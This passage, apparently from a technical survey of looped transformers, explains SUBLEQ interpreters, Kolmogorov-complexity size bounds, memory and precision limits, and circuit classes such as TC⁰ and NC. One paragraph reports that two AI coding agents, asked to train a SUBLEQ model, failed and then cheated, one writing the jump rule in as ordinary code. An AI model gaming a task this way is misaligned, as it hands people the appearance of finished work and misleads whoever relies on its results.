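Liang and colleagues present the smaller amount of computation per pass as an advantage over the looped transformer. But as Giannou and colleagues point out, the computation for attention grows like $nd$ if only the scratchpad columns attend to the whole input. Most of the advantage then disappears. The network without attention also handles integers one bit at a time, so an instruction on eight-bit numbers takes at least eight passes.

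The construction also has a flaw. It multiplies activations together to add two bits and to choose the next address, which a ReLU layer, as the paper defines it, cannot do. The design looks repairable, though perhaps not with exactly 23 layers, because $\mathrm{ReLU}(a + b - 1)$ equals the product $ab$ when $a$ and $b$ are each 0 or 1.

An even older kind of network can also run SUBLEQ. *Universal Construction and Exact Self-Reproduction in Ternary McCulloch-Pitts Networks* (2026) builds the machine from threshold units, a model of the neuron from 1943. The tape is outside the network, in a device that reads and changes certain entries of the state between steps.

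### A SUBLEQ computer found by training

The designers of these machines worked out the weights by hand. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, who helped design the original SUBLEQ transformer, reports in *Can You Train a Computer?* (2026) that gradient descent can also find weights for such a machine. His report is a blog post and has not been peer-reviewed, but he has published the code and the trained model.

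Papailiopoulos and a student had tried this about two years earlier and given up within a few weeks. This time he gave the task to two AI coding agents, Claude Code and Codex. Both failed to train a model and then cheated. Codex, for example, wrote the jump rule into the network as ordinary program code. Claude Code then produced a legitimate hand-built SUBLEQ transformer with only four layers, but that model needs a separate token for each of about 65,000 integers, which makes larger integers impractical. After closer direction from Papailiopoulos, Claude Code also trained a working model.

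The trained model is a standard transformer with six layers, a width of 256 and 4.9 million parameters. The computer it imitates has 32 memory cells, which hold both the program and its data. Each cell holds a whole number from −128 to 127. The model receives 33 tokens, one for each cell and one for the program counter, and predicts their values after one instruction. The loop feeds these predictions back in as the next input, so it passes a list of 33 small integers between iterations, unlike the hand-built designs, which pass a table of activations.

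An ordinary SUBLEQ interpreter generated the training data as pairs of states before and after a single instruction. Most pairs came from random programs, and the model never saw a complete run of any program. One instruction changes only two of the 33 tokens, so a model that simply copied its input would be about 94 per cent accurate without learning anything. The training therefore penalised errors in the changed tokens 100 times as heavily as errors in the others.

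The model correctly predicted all of the roughly 3,700 unseen single steps it was tested on. Papailiopoulos then looped it to run programs for multiplication, division, square roots and Fibonacci numbers. Of about 800 runs, more than 99.5 per cent gave the right answer. The longest correct run, which computed the square root of 100, took 61 passes. Nearly all the errors were in copying cells that should have stayed the same, and none were in cells that an instruction was supposed to change.

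An accuracy of 99.5 per cent, though good for a neural network, is poor for a computer. If every run had taken 60 passes, that accuracy would mean about one bad pass in 12,000. Assuming errors are independent, a program of 10,000 passes would then finish without an error only about 43 per cent of the time. The hand-built machines avoid this because their rounding step removes small errors before they build up.

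Papailiopoulos also acknowledges that the machine has bounded memory and is "not a practical CPU". The agents did not solve the problem alone, since he suggested some of the most important ideas, including splitting numbers into bytes. Codex attempted a version with 24-bit integers but never reached the required accuracy of 99 per cent. The experiment shows that training on an interpreter's steps can produce an interpreter, but not that training on ordinary text would.

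### The interpreter and the program

A few million weights are enough because they only have to encode how to carry out one instruction. The block acts as an interpreter, a program that runs other programs.

The state holds the particular program. Loom's Snake game has 210 instructions and its shooting game has 531, and both run on the same 4.7 million weights. Each instruction takes 30 bits (three ten-bit addresses), so the shooting game takes up about two kilobytes. Inspecting only the weights would show how the machine executes instructions but not which game it was playing.

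*Loom* contrasts this arrangement with a 2026 design by Christos Tzamos at the company Percepta, which has seven layers and a width of only 36 and runs WebAssembly, a low-level code that web browsers execute. According to the paper, Percepta's network has its execution logic in the weights and takes programs as input tokens, while Loom keeps programs in the state. But Loom's weights also contain an interpreter, and its programs also arrive with the input. A clearer difference is that Percepta's network writes out a record of its work that grows with every step, while Loom's state stays the same size.

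*Fixed Universal Transformers* puts the program in the input embedding, the table of numbers that converts each token into a column. It proves that, among transformers with attention but no feed-forward part, one fixed transformer can reproduce any other that has the same number of heads and layers and is no wider than a given limit, if it is given the right embedding. One version loops a single layer. Almost any random choice of weights for the fixed part also works if the embedding is wide enough.

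The embedding has to hold all the weights of the transformer being imitated, so it can become very large. For a target with six layers, one head and a width of 64, an embedding width of 896 is enough, but with eight heads the formula gives about 55 million. Information can take a different route through the heads at every layer, and the construction reserves space for each of the $8^6$ possible routes. The paper proves that this exponential growth is unavoidable for any method that copies the target's attention patterns.

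This is a weaker kind of universality than Turing completeness, because the fixed transformer imitates only networks of bounded size and loops only as many times as the target has layers. The result still matters for how a limit on parameters would work, because a limit that covered only the repeated block would leave out the embedding, which developers normally count among a model's parameters.

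### When the program is built into the weights

A looped network can also have one program built into its weights, so that it computes a single function $f$ and needs no instructions in its input. Musat describes how large such a network must be in terms of the Kolmogorov complexity of $f$. This quantity, written $K(f)$, is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes $f$ in some fixed programming language.

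Musat considers looped transformers whose weights are all multiples of a small constant $\delta$, up to some maximum size. He measures a network by its weight norm, $\|\theta\|_p^p$, which is the sum of the absolute values of all the weights, each raised to the power $p$. With $p = 2$ this is the sum of squares, which developers often keep small during training by a technique called weight decay. For functions that give an answer on every input, the smallest possible norm satisfies

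$$\min_{\theta \text{ computes } f} \frac{\|\theta\|_p^p}{\delta^p} \;\sim\; \frac{K(f)}{\log_2 K(f)}$$

where $\sim$ means that the ratio of the two sides approaches 1 as $K(f)$ grows. Every nonzero weight adds at least 1 to the left side, and a weight of $\delta$ or $-\delta$ adds exactly 1. For the most economical networks, the left side is therefore close to the number of nonzero weights.

The proof has two directions. To show that the network can't be any smaller, Musat turns a network into a program. Suppose a network has $k$ nonzero weights. At most $k$ of its neurons receive any input through a nonzero weight, and the rest can go. A program can then describe the network by listing where the nonzero weights are, at about $\log_2 k$ bits each, and what their values are, at a constant number of bits each. Adding a general simulator for such networks, which has a fixed length, gives a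 complete program for $f$:

$$K(f) \le k \log_2 k + O(k)$$

If $k$ were much smaller than $K(f)/\log_2 K(f)$, this program would be shorter than the shortest one possible.

To show that a network of that size is enough, Musat turns a program into a network by storing it in the pattern of zeros and nonzeros in a large square matrix. If the matrix is mostly zeros, each nonzero entry could be in many places, so its position alone can encode many bits. For a program of $m$ bits, he uses a matrix with about $m/(\log_2 m)^2$ rows and columns, which has enough patterns to represent every program of that length. For large $m$, about $m/\log_2 m$ of the entries need to be nonzero.

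The network also has to read the matrix back. It keeps two counters, one for the row and one for the column, and each is a list of zeros with a single 1 marking the current place. If $\mathbf{r}$ and $\mathbf{c}$ are the two lists and $W$ is the matrix, then

$$z = \mathbf{1}^{\top}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W\mathbf{c} + \delta\mathbf{r} - \delta\mathbf{1})$$

is the entry at that place. Multiplying by $\mathbf{c}$ selects a column, and subtracting $\delta$ everywhere except in the chosen row makes the ReLU output zero for all the other rows. The loop steps through the matrix in this way and copies the entries into the state. A universal machine of fixed size, built into the same network, then runs the stored program.

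The formula holds in the limit of long programs, and convergence to it is slow. With the matrix sizes in the proof, the method doesn't work for programs of 65,536 bits or fewer. For a program of a million bits, it uses about 375,000 nonzero entries, whereas $m/\log_2 m$ is about 50,000. It also reads one entry per pass, so it needs over six million passes to unpack the program before running it. The theorem therefore can't be used to calculate the size of a practical network.

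Musat's result concerns the best possible weights, and he doesn't address whether gradient descent reaches them. He also shows that if weights are drawn independently at random, then as networks grow, either almost none have small norms or almost all never output anything. The paper is a preprint, and he says that AI tools helped construct the proofs, which he checked.

### What a limit on parameters would limit

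The first half of Musat's proof applies to networks of any size, and it shows that limiting a network's parameters limits the length of its built-in program. A network with a million nonzero weights can't have a built-in program much longer than a few megabytes. Anything that takes more than that to specify, such as a large store of facts, has to come from outside the weights.

A limit on parameters does not bound the number of passes, however, because $K(f)$ does not measure running time. Even the four-line multiplication program in the previous section could run for more than a thousand passes.

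The number of parameters doesn't limit what a user can load as input. Once the weights implement a universal machine, a longer program needs more state but no more parameters, at least where the weights don't depend on the size of the memory.

Loom suggests how few parameters a fixed, general-purpose interpreter can need. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters, about 37,000 times as many as Loom. A cap on parameter count low enough to rule out an interpreter like Loom would therefore also rule out practically every modern language model.

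## What the universality claim assumes about memory and precision

Every looped transformer that can be built has limited memory. Its state has a fixed number of rows and columns, and the hardware stores each entry in a fixed number of bits, so the state can take only finitely many values. The transformer is therefore a finite-state machine, which isn't universal. This objection holds for every design in the previous two sections, but it doesn't establish how many values the state can take, or which parts of the machine have to change when it gets more memory.

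### How long a finite machine can run

Suppose the state has $n$ columns and $d$ rows, and each entry takes $p$ bits. The whole state then has

$$B = n \times d \times p$$

bits, and at most $2^B$ possible values. The block is deterministic, meaning that the same state going in always gives the same state coming out. If the state after pass 900 is identical to the state after pass 400, then pass 901 repeats pass 401, and the machine goes round the same 500 passes forever. With only $2^B$ values available, a repeat must come within $2^B$ passes. A program that hasn't finished by then never will.

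A tiny state limits how long a program can run without repeating itself. In the program that adds 3 and 4, only three four-bit memory cells and a program counter with four possible values can both change between passes and affect the result. They have $2^{12} \times 4 = 16{,}384$ possible combinations, so any longer run of that program repeats earlier states.

But each extra bit doubles the limit on passes. For $B = 100$, the limit is about $1.3 \times 10^{30}$, which would take 40 trillion years to reach at a billion passes per second. A program can use nearly all of these passes, for instance by repeatedly adding 1 to a 100-bit number. A memory of 100 bits is very small, enough for about a dozen letters of text. Papailiopoulos's small trained machine has 256 bits in its memory cells alone. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) gives 256,000 tokens as an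 example of a real model's context window (the stretch of text it can attend to). At 16 bits per token, that is about four million bits, so the number of possible states has over a million digits.

A machine with finite memory can't do some simple tasks for inputs of every length. Suppose a system with 100 bits of memory reads two binary strings, one after the other, and has to check whether they are the same. There are $2^{101}$ strings of 101 digits but only $2^{100}$ states, so at least two different first strings leave the system in the same state. It then treats them alike, so it will get at least one comparison wrong. *Position* (Cui, Wei and He, 2026) lists this task, along with recognising palindromes and checking binary addition, among those that a transformer with a fixed window and fixed precision cannot do in general if it handles long inputs by summarising the earlier parts.

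So the objection shows that no system of fixed size is literally universal, which is equally true of a laptop. This puts no useful limit on what such a system can compute, because nobody could run $2^B$ passes for a state of even modest size.

### One machine or a family of machines

Cui and colleagues also distinguish a fixed system, in which one model handles inputs of every length, from a scaling family, in which longer inputs get a model with a longer window or higher precision. Turing completeness is a property of a fixed system, but they argue that most proofs about transformers, including the one for the looped design of Giannou and colleagues, only establish something about a scaling family. They compare these proofs with a 1972 result by Savage, which turns any Turing machine with a time limit into a series of logic circuits, one for each input length, none of which is universal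 by itself.

When a laptop runs out of memory, its owner can add a disk and keep the same processor, but a circuit must be replaced to handle a longer input. Whether a looped transformer is more like the laptop or the circuit depends on how each proof makes $B$ grow. A proof can increase the number of columns, rows or bits per entry.

Siegelmann and Sontag's 1990s proof for recurrent networks expands memory only by increasing the bits per entry. A single number can hold a stack of digits. If the stack is 3, 1, 4, the number is 0.314. To put a 2 on top, the network adds 2 and divides by ten, which gives 0.2314. To remove the 2, it multiplies by ten and drops the whole-number part. The number of neurons stays fixed, but the activations need more digits as the stack grows. On real hardware, a 16-bit number can't hold more than 16 bits of memory.

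Giannou and colleagues add columns instead, which also widens the state a little because more columns need longer addresses. A wider state needs larger weight matrices, so strictly speaking each memory size has its own network, although one recipe produces all of them. They note that higher precision could replace the extra width, since an address could be stored as one long number instead of as separate digits.

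Longer addresses enlarge the transformer only slightly, but longer integers can enlarge it a lot. A program for the paper's SUBLEQ machine can't compute addresses, so it can only use the memory cells that its instructions name, however many columns the state has. If a fixed program needs more memory for a longer input, it has to store the extra data in longer integers. The proof of universality relies on longer integers because it uses the Minsky machine, whose counters can hold numbers of any size. A counter needs about 1,000 digits to represent a tape of 1,000 binary cells. At three rows per digit, this makes the transformer more than 3,000 rows wide. By the rough estimate in the previous section, it would then have over a billion parameters, nearly all of them zeros. FLEQ programs that edit the addresses in their own instructions don't need longer integers to get more memory, because they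 can move on to new columns.

The user of this design also has to choose the size of the memory before the run starts. Pérez, Marinković and Barceló (2019), in *On the Turing Completeness of Modern Neural Network Architectures*, discuss the same difficulty in another architecture, the Neural GPU. They call padding the input with blank symbols only a partial solution, since nobody can decide in advance how much memory a problem will take. (In practice, a user whose program runs out can start again with twice as much.)

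Musat avoids the choice by adding one blank column after every pass. An input of $k$ symbols starts with $k + 2$ columns and has $k + 2 + t$ after $t$ passes. The weights that handle position only cover distances up to a fixed radius, so the same weights work at every length. The drawback is that the state grows even when the program doesn't use the extra columns. A program that uses only ten cells still has more than a million columns after a million passes.

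### From a full history to a sliding window

*Attention is Turing Complete* (Pérez, Barceló and Marinkovic, 2021) gives an earlier proof in which memory also grows with running time, but the network never stores a tape. The proof uses an ordinary transformer with one encoder layer, which reads the input, and three decoder layers, which write the output. The transformer writes one vector for each step of a Turing machine and can look back at all the earlier vectors. Each vector records the machine's state, the symbol under the head and the direction of the last move.

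The network works out the contents of a cell from the history each time the machine reads it. To produce the next vector, the first decoder layer looks up the rule for the current state and symbol. The second averages all the head's moves so far, counting a step right as +1 and a step left as −1. This average multiplied by the number of steps is the head's position. The third layer finds the last step at which the head was on that cell and copies the symbol that the machine wrote there. If there was no such step, the cell is blank or still holds its input symbol, which the network gets from the encoder.

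Storing a full history takes far more memory than the computation needs. The 100-bit counter needs about 100 cells of tape, but a full record of its run would have more than $10^{30}$ entries. *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete* (Li and Wang, 2025) proves that a window proportional to the length of the tape is enough, and that neither the number of parameters nor their precision has to grow.

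Small looped transformers imitate a Post machine, which has a queue instead of a tape. At each step, the machine removes the symbol at the front, looks up a rule, and adds a symbol at the back. It can simulate a Turing machine by treating the queue as a ring and rotating it until the right cell reaches the front.

The transformer's window serves as the queue. It holds $s$ tokens, and the oldest drops out each time the model writes a new one. Each token stands for a symbol together with the machine's internal state. A position code marks the newest token with 1, the oldest with 2 and all the others with 0, so attention can pick out the oldest. The feed-forward network combines that token's symbol with the state in the newest token, looks up the rule and produces the next token. Each step takes one layer with one attention head. To give the machine a longer tape, the user lengthens the window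 and moves the code 2 to the new oldest position, without changing the other parameters.

The theorem says that for any memory bound $s(n)$ at least as large as the input length $n$,

$$\mathsf{WINDOW}[s(n)] = \mathsf{SPACE}[s(n)]$$

The left side is the set of yes-or-no problems that a transformer with a constant number of bits in its parameters can solve with a window of order $s(n)$ tokens. The right side is the set that a Turing machine can solve on order $s(n)$ cells of tape. Because turning the ring takes time, the transformer writes on the order of $t \times s$ tokens to simulate $t$ steps of a Turing machine on $s$ cells. A million steps on 1,000 cells could take around a billion tokens.

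This loop runs through written tokens, so it is a form of chain of thought, not a looped block. Zhou and Lu (2026), in *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers*, adapt it to a block that performs several of the machine's steps for each token it writes. The precision of the activations also stays constant. But they assume that the input is already in the model's cache, which stores intermediate results for earlier tokens, and they don't count the computation needed to put it there.

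| Proof | What has to grow | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Siegelmann and Sontag | precision of activations | neurons and weights |
| Giannou and colleagues | columns, width and number of weights | stored layers |
| Pérez and colleagues | one column per step, and precision | layers and width |
| Musat | one column per pass | layers, weights and their precision |
| Li and Wang | window, in proportion to the tape | layers, number of weights and precision |

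Cui and colleagues still class Li and Wang's result as a scaling family because the context window grows, which is a reasonable definition. This classification makes no difference to a cap on parameters or layers. Every model in the family has the same number of each, so the cap would allow all of them or none.

A fixed window doesn't limit the system's memory, because the software around a model can store text outside the window. Cui and colleagues work out what a fixed model can do with different kinds of software. If the software keeps replacing old text with a summary, the system is a finite-state machine. If it instead keeps the whole text, and at each step gives the model the beginning, removes the first token and adds the model's output at the end, the text never gets longer than the input. The system can then do whatever a Turing machine can do with a tape proportional in length to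 its input. A two-token window is enough for this. If each step can add two tokens, the text can grow without limit, and earlier work that they cite proves that such systems are Turing complete. They also warn that these results are meaningful only if the software is simple, because software that can run Python programs makes the whole system universal whatever the transformer does.

### Precision, and errors that build up

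The construction by Pérez and colleagues requires growing precision because it numbers the steps. The position code for step $n$ contains $n$, $1/n$ and $1/n^2$, and the network has to distinguish each step's code from all the others. Fixed precision allows only finitely many codes, so different steps eventually share one.

Their model needs precision that grows with the length of the run, which is a serious weakness. They prove that without position codes, a transformer gives the same output for any two inputs that contain the same symbols in the same proportions, such as *aabb* and *aaabbb*, so it can't tell whether the number of *a*'s is even. Fixed precision allows only a finite set of position codes, which amounts to a larger alphabet, so they conclude that their transformer isn't Turing complete at fixed precision. The precision can grow slowly, though, because about $\log_2 T$ bits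 are enough for a run of $T$ steps, which is 20 bits for a million steps and 40 for a trillion. Kolaitis and Sengupta report that research on transformers often assumes precision that grows with the logarithm of the input length.

Li and Wang's construction needs only constant precision because its position codes depend on a token's distance from the newest token, instead of numbering every token. Three code values are enough for a window of any length. The negative result of Pérez and colleagues therefore depends on how their transformer represents position, and does not rule out universality at fixed precision in general.

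Numerical precision limits the length of the numbers the SUBLEQ machine can add. Every entry of its state is −1, 0 or +1 between passes, but during a pass the adder turns strings of digits into ordinary integers, which reach $2^{N+1} - 2$ for $N$-digit numbers. The common 32-bit floating-point format represents every integer exactly only up to $2^{24}$, so the adder is safe up to about 23 digits. Longer numbers would need a more precise format, or an adder that works in pieces and takes more layers or passes.

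Small errors are a separate problem because they can accumulate over repeated passes through the loop. When softmax looks up an address, it gives a little weight to the wrong columns. As a result, even a memory cell that a write doesn't address gets its own contents back with a trace of its neighbours' mixed in. In the ten-column example with $\lambda = 5$, an entry could in the worst case drift by one half in roughly a thousand passes. Raising $\lambda$ to 10 would only postpone this to tens of millions of passes.

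The rounding layer at the end of the block prevents this drift as long as the error within a single pass stays below one half. This is easy to achieve because most wrong addresses differ from the right one in several digits and get almost no weight. At $\lambda = 5$, wrong addresses get only about 0.1 per cent of the weight in total, even with a million columns. Digital electronics likewise restores each signal to 0 or 1 before errors can build up.

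Pérez and colleagues and Li and Wang use hard attention instead, which gives all the weight to the highest score and so leaves no error. (If several columns tie, they share the weight equally.) *Ask, and it shall be given* (2024), which proves that one fixed transformer can compute any computable function if it gets the right prompt, acknowledges that real transformers use softmax. Limited precision can make softmax behave like hard attention. With $\lambda = 10$, a wrong column gets at most $2 \times 10^{-9}$ times the weight of the right one. The smallest positive number in the standard 16-bit format is about $6 \times 10^{-8}$, so the hardware would round the wrong column's weight to zero. Zhou and Lu extend their construction to softmax with constant precision, under arithmetic rules they specify.

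Neither method helps once an entry has moved past the halfway point, because rounding then makes the wrong value permanent. Papailiopoulos's trained machine turns its state into whole numbers after every step, but it still makes mistakes because the network sometimes predicts the wrong number.

### How a construction signals that it has finished

A program's running time can depend on its input, so the user needs a way to tell whether the calculation has finished. The SUBLEQ machine has no special signal for this, but the user can check whether the program counter points to the instruction that a finished program repeats.

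Pérez and colleagues designate certain output vectors as final. The network accepts an input if it produces one of these at any step, however late. If it has produced none after a million steps, the machine might never accept the input, or it might need more time.

Musat builds the signal into the network with two neurons that read the first column after every pass. If the first neuron is positive, the network emits a symbol. If the second is positive, the network stops, and its output is the list of symbols emitted so far. If the second neuron never becomes positive, the output "remains undefined", even if the network has already emitted symbols.

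"Undefined" in the mathematical sense means that the function has no value for that input. A user would only see the network keep running, with no error message or special symbol. Suppose a program looks for an odd perfect number (an odd number that equals the sum of its smaller divisors) and stops when it finds one. Mathematicians don't know whether any exist, so nobody knows whether the program's output is defined.

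Zhou and Lu face a smaller difficulty. Their block runs a fixed number of times for each token, but the simulated machine may stop before the last pass. They make the stopping state permanent, so once the machine enters it, the remaining passes write blanks and do not change the result.

### The result in exact terms

A single transformer, with a fixed number of stored layers and a fixed number of weights of fixed precision, can run every program. It gives the right answer for any program that finishes, if it has enough memory for the program, its input and its working data, and the loop runs long enough. The memory has to grow with the space the program uses, and the number of passes with its running time, with no limit set in advance on either. The number of stored layers doesn't have to grow in any of these constructions, and neither does the number of weights, except in the design of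 Giannou and colleagues.

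## What can be computed within a given number of passes

A looped transformer can run every program only if nothing limits its passes, and any real system will have a limit. The problems it can still solve depend on how the limit varies with the input length, $n$. The limit could be ten passes for every input, $\log_2 n$ passes (10 for an input of 1,024 tokens, 20 for about a million), or $n^2$ passes. The weights can stay the same in all three cases. Each kind of limit matches a class of problems that theorists had already defined for logic circuits.

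### Circuits and their depth

A Boolean circuit is a network of gates, each of which takes in bits and outputs one bit. An AND gate outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1, an OR gate outputs 1 if at least one input is 1, and a NOT gate reverses its single input. A threshold gate outputs 1 if at least a set number of its inputs are 1. The size of a circuit is its number of gates, and its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to the output. If every gate takes one time step and gates can run in parallel, the depth is the number of steps the circuit needs.

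A circuit has a fixed number of inputs, so solving a problem for all input lengths $n$ takes a family of circuits, one per length. Theorists require that one simple program can generate every circuit in the family. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (Svete, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) explains that without this requirement, the circuit for length $n$ could store whether the $n$-th Turing machine halts, which no program can work out in general. Theorists also limit each circuit's size to a polynomial in $n$, meaning at most about $n^k$ gates for some fixed $k$.

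The smallest class needed here is AC⁰, which allows circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates whose depth is the same for every input length. Checking whether a string contains two 1s in a row is in AC⁰, because a circuit can use one AND gate for each pair of neighbouring bits and one OR gate over all the results.

TC⁰ adds threshold gates. It contains parity, the problem of deciding whether the number of 1s in the input is odd. One row of gates tests whether the input has at least one 1, at least two, at least three and so on. Adding the odd-numbered outputs and subtracting the even-numbered ones gives 1 if the count is odd and 0 if it is even, which a last threshold gate can check. For 1011, the first three gates output 1 and the fourth outputs 0, so the sum is $1 - 1 + 1 - 0 = 1$ and the count is odd. TC⁰ also contains multiplication and division of whole numbers.

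In the class TC^d, the depth can grow in proportion to $(\log n)^d$, usually written $\log^d n$. Deciding whether a network of roads connects two towns is in TC¹. NC contains every problem in TC^d for some $d$. These are the problems that a very large number of processors working in parallel could solve in very little time.

P is the class of problems that an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps polynomial in $n$. One example is computing the output of a given circuit on a given input. The gates may form a long chain in which each needs the output of the one before, and nobody knows a general way to shorten this sequence of steps.

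### A fixed number of passes

A few levels of gates can compute a transformer layer. The hardest step is averaging numbers from up to $n$ columns, which requires threshold gates but only a fixed depth of them. A circuit of fixed depth can therefore compute a block that makes a fixed number of passes, so everything the block can solve is in TC⁰. Kolaitis and Sengupta state this result for transformers whose internal numbers have about $\log n$ bits. With a constant number of bits, the transformer can't count without limit, and everything it can solve is in AC⁰.

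The TC⁰ bound is the same for one pass as for a thousand, provided the number of passes doesn't grow with the input. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) shows that a fixed-depth transformer stays within TC⁰ even if its width grows polynomially in the input length $n$.

### Ten passes through a graph

Letting the number of passes grow even slightly seems to make a large difference. Suppose a graph has 1,024 nodes, and the task is to decide whether any path leads from node $s$ to node $t$. The obvious method is to start at $s$ and mark its neighbours, then their neighbours, and so on. This can take 1,023 steps, because the shortest path could go through every node.

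Path doubling is much faster. It keeps a table $B$ with an entry for every pair of nodes. At first, $B(i,j)$ is 1 if an edge leads from $i$ to $j$ or if $i$ and $j$ are the same node. Each round then updates all the entries at once:

$$B_{\ell+1}(i,j) = 1 \quad \text{if } B_\ell(i,k) = B_\ell(k,j) = 1 \text{ for some node } k$$

On a path through nodes 0 to 8, the first round joins the edges from 0 to 1 and from 1 to 2 to link 0 to 2. The same round also links 2 to 4, 4 to 6 and 6 to 8. The second round joins these pieces to link 0 to 4 and 4 to 8, and the third links 0 to 8. After $\ell$ rounds the table covers all paths of up to $2^\ell$ edges. Ten rounds cover paths of up to 1,024 edges, which is enough because the longest possible shortest path has 1,023.

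Merrill and Sabharwal build this method into a looped transformer. Seventeen layers run once at the start to set up the table, two layers form the loop, and one layer at the end reads the entry for $s$ and $t$. The first looped layer checks, for every triple of nodes $(i, k, j)$, whether $i$ leads to $k$ and $k$ leads to $j$. The second checks, for every pair $(i, j)$, whether any $k$ passed that check. With 1,024 nodes, the loop runs 10 times, so the transformer stores 20 layers but applies 38.

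A transformer limited to ten passes can therefore compute more than it seems. Ten passes of the SUBLEQ machine carry out ten subtractions, but in this design each pass makes about a billion checks in parallel, so ten are enough to search the whole graph.

Other layer designs can extend the reach even faster. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (2025) describes a transformer in which each layer effectively multiplies three copies of its table, two in the attention scores and one in the content that attention retrieves. The reach triples with every layer, so seven layers cover 1,023 edges, but each layer also doubles the width of the state.

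No one has proved that connectivity needs about $\log n$ rounds. *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (2024) discusses the same question for networks of computers with limited memory that exchange messages in rounds. Every known method for these networks seems to need about $\log n$ rounds, and researchers conjecture that none can do better.

Doubling also works for tasks that seem to involve only keeping track of changes. Suppose someone shuffles five cups 1,024 times and the task is to say where each cup ends up. Two successive shuffles are equivalent to one shuffle, so a network can combine the shuffles in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, finishing in ten rounds. Merrill and Sabharwal prove that a looped block of eight layers, followed by nine more layers that run once, can do this for any task that a finite-state machine can do.

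They also trained unlooped transformers on a version of the shuffling task with 60 possible shuffles, and measured the longest sequence on which each model was at least 95 per cent accurate. Each doubling of the length required about 4.8 more layers, close to the four that their construction needs when every layer has its own weights. According to their fitted lines, a model with 6 layers and a width of 512 handles about 23 shuffles. Doubling the width raises this to about 30, while increasing the number of layers to 24 at the original width raises it to about 310.

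### What padding adds

The graph search requires a very large number of tokens. The table has $1{,}024^2$ entries, or about a million, and each takes one input token. The design adds another $1{,}024^3$ blank tokens, or about 1.07 billion, to hold the results of the checks on triples. That is more than 4,000 times the 256,000-token context window that Kolaitis and Sengupta mention.

These blank tokens are called padding. They require no extra weights, and each gives the block another column in which to store and combine results. Chain of thought also lengthens the input, but the model has to generate those tokens one after another. Padding tokens are all present from the start, so the block can process them in parallel.

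Padding matters because attention compares columns in pairs, making about $n^2$ comparisons per layer for $n$ columns, while a problem in TC⁰ may require $n^3$ or $n^{10}$ gates. In *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025), $n^k$ padding tokens provide one column for each choice of $k$ positions in the input, so the transformer can test a statement about $k$ positions for all choices at once. With polynomial padding and a fixed number of passes, the transformer can solve every problem in TC⁰ and no others.

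Svete and colleagues conjecture that transformers without padding fall short of this, at least when each column holds only about $\log n$ bits. They say that *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (2025) proves one case, where precision is constant and the weights may differ arbitrarily between input lengths.

In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, Merrill and Sabharwal calculate that an ordinary 32-layer transformer could solve connectivity for graphs of up to 128 nodes, and an 80-layer one for up to 2.1 billion, which they call practically unbounded. But the same construction needs about two million padding tokens for 128 nodes and about $10^{28}$ for 2.1 billion, so memory would limit the size of the graph long before depth did.

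### From TC¹ to NC

Merrill and Sabharwal's paper on padding shows that, for any $d \geq 1$, a looped transformer with polynomial padding and on the order of $\log^d n$ passes can solve exactly the problems in TC^d. The same weights work for inputs of every length.

One half of the proof is simple. Each pass can be written as a circuit of fixed depth, so $\log^d n$ passes make a circuit whose depth is of order $\log^d n$.

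For the other half, they show that a looped transformer can evaluate any circuit it receives as input. In each pass, the block finds the gates whose inputs are already known and computes their outputs, so it needs about one pass per level of the circuit. To solve another problem in TC^d, the transformer first translates the problem into a circuit and then evaluates the circuit. The translation needs only logarithmic working memory, and any such computation reduces to graph connectivity, which the transformer can solve by path doubling in about $\log n$ passes.

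If the passes can grow as any fixed power of $\log n$, the transformer can solve everything in NC. Merrill and Sabharwal give examples that it still couldn't solve unless NC equals P, a possibility that most theorists doubt. Besides evaluating circuits of any depth, they include checking whether a set of rules of the form "if A and B, then C" leads to a contradiction. (Their list also has linear equalities, but fast parallel methods exist for those, so they probably mean inequalities.)

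Svete and colleagues refine these results by varying the precision. With $\log^d n$ passes, transformers compute AC^d, which is defined like TC^d but without threshold gates, if their activations have a constant number of bits, and TC^d if the precision grows with input length. About $\log n$ bits are enough for TC^d, and more bits or a wider state would add no computational power. Each column still needs about $\log n$ bits for its address, so a constant-precision transformer must get wider as inputs get longer. The results hold for both softmax and hard attention, but the proofs assume fixed-point arithmetic and may not all carry over to the floating-point numbers that most hardware uses.

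Low precision increases the number of passes by at most a factor of about $\log n$, because a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates can simulate a threshold gate in depth about $\log n$. So the union of AC^d over all $d$ is NC, and so is the union of TC^d.

### Passes compared with written steps

Merrill and Sabharwal's theorems cover numbers of passes that grow as a power of $\log n$. Xu and Sato (2025) show in *To CoT or To Loop?* that, for any polynomial number of passes $T(n)$, looped transformers solve exactly the problems that threshold circuits of polynomial size and depth $T(n)$ can solve. For chain of thought, they cite an earlier theorem in which the number of written tokens corresponds to circuit size rather than depth.

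Combining 1,024 shuffles of the cups takes 1,023 operations, so a model that writes down one result at a time needs 1,023 steps. The operations can be arranged in a tree ten levels deep, so a loop that does a whole level in each pass needs ten passes.

Unlike Merrill and Sabharwal, Xu and Sato allow a different model for each input length $n$, with an embedding that can grow polynomially in $n$. Their theorem therefore doesn't show what one fixed set of weights can do.

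A short chain of thought adds little computational power. A model that writes $\log_2 n$ tokens using two symbols can produce only $n$ different chains. A circuit of fixed depth can test all of them at once, checking whether each token is the one the model would have written next. With a larger vocabulary, the number of chains is a higher power of $n$, but still polynomial. So a model with $\log n$ tokens of chain of thought stays within TC⁰, whereas a loop with $\log n$ passes can solve connectivity. A circuit can't test every possible state of the loop this way, because the state holds too many bits.

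The advantage can reverse if the model picks its tokens at random. Xu and Sato show that chain of thought can then estimate how many solutions certain problems have, and they expect a deterministic loop to be worse at this task. Kolaitis and Sengupta report that chain of thought with a polynomial number of tokens can solve exactly the problems in P.

### Polynomially many passes, and no limit

A looped transformer with polynomially many passes and polynomial padding can solve exactly the problems in P. It can solve all of them because each one translates into a circuit of polynomial size, which the transformer can evaluate one level per pass. It can't solve any others because an ordinary computer can simulate each pass in polynomial time.

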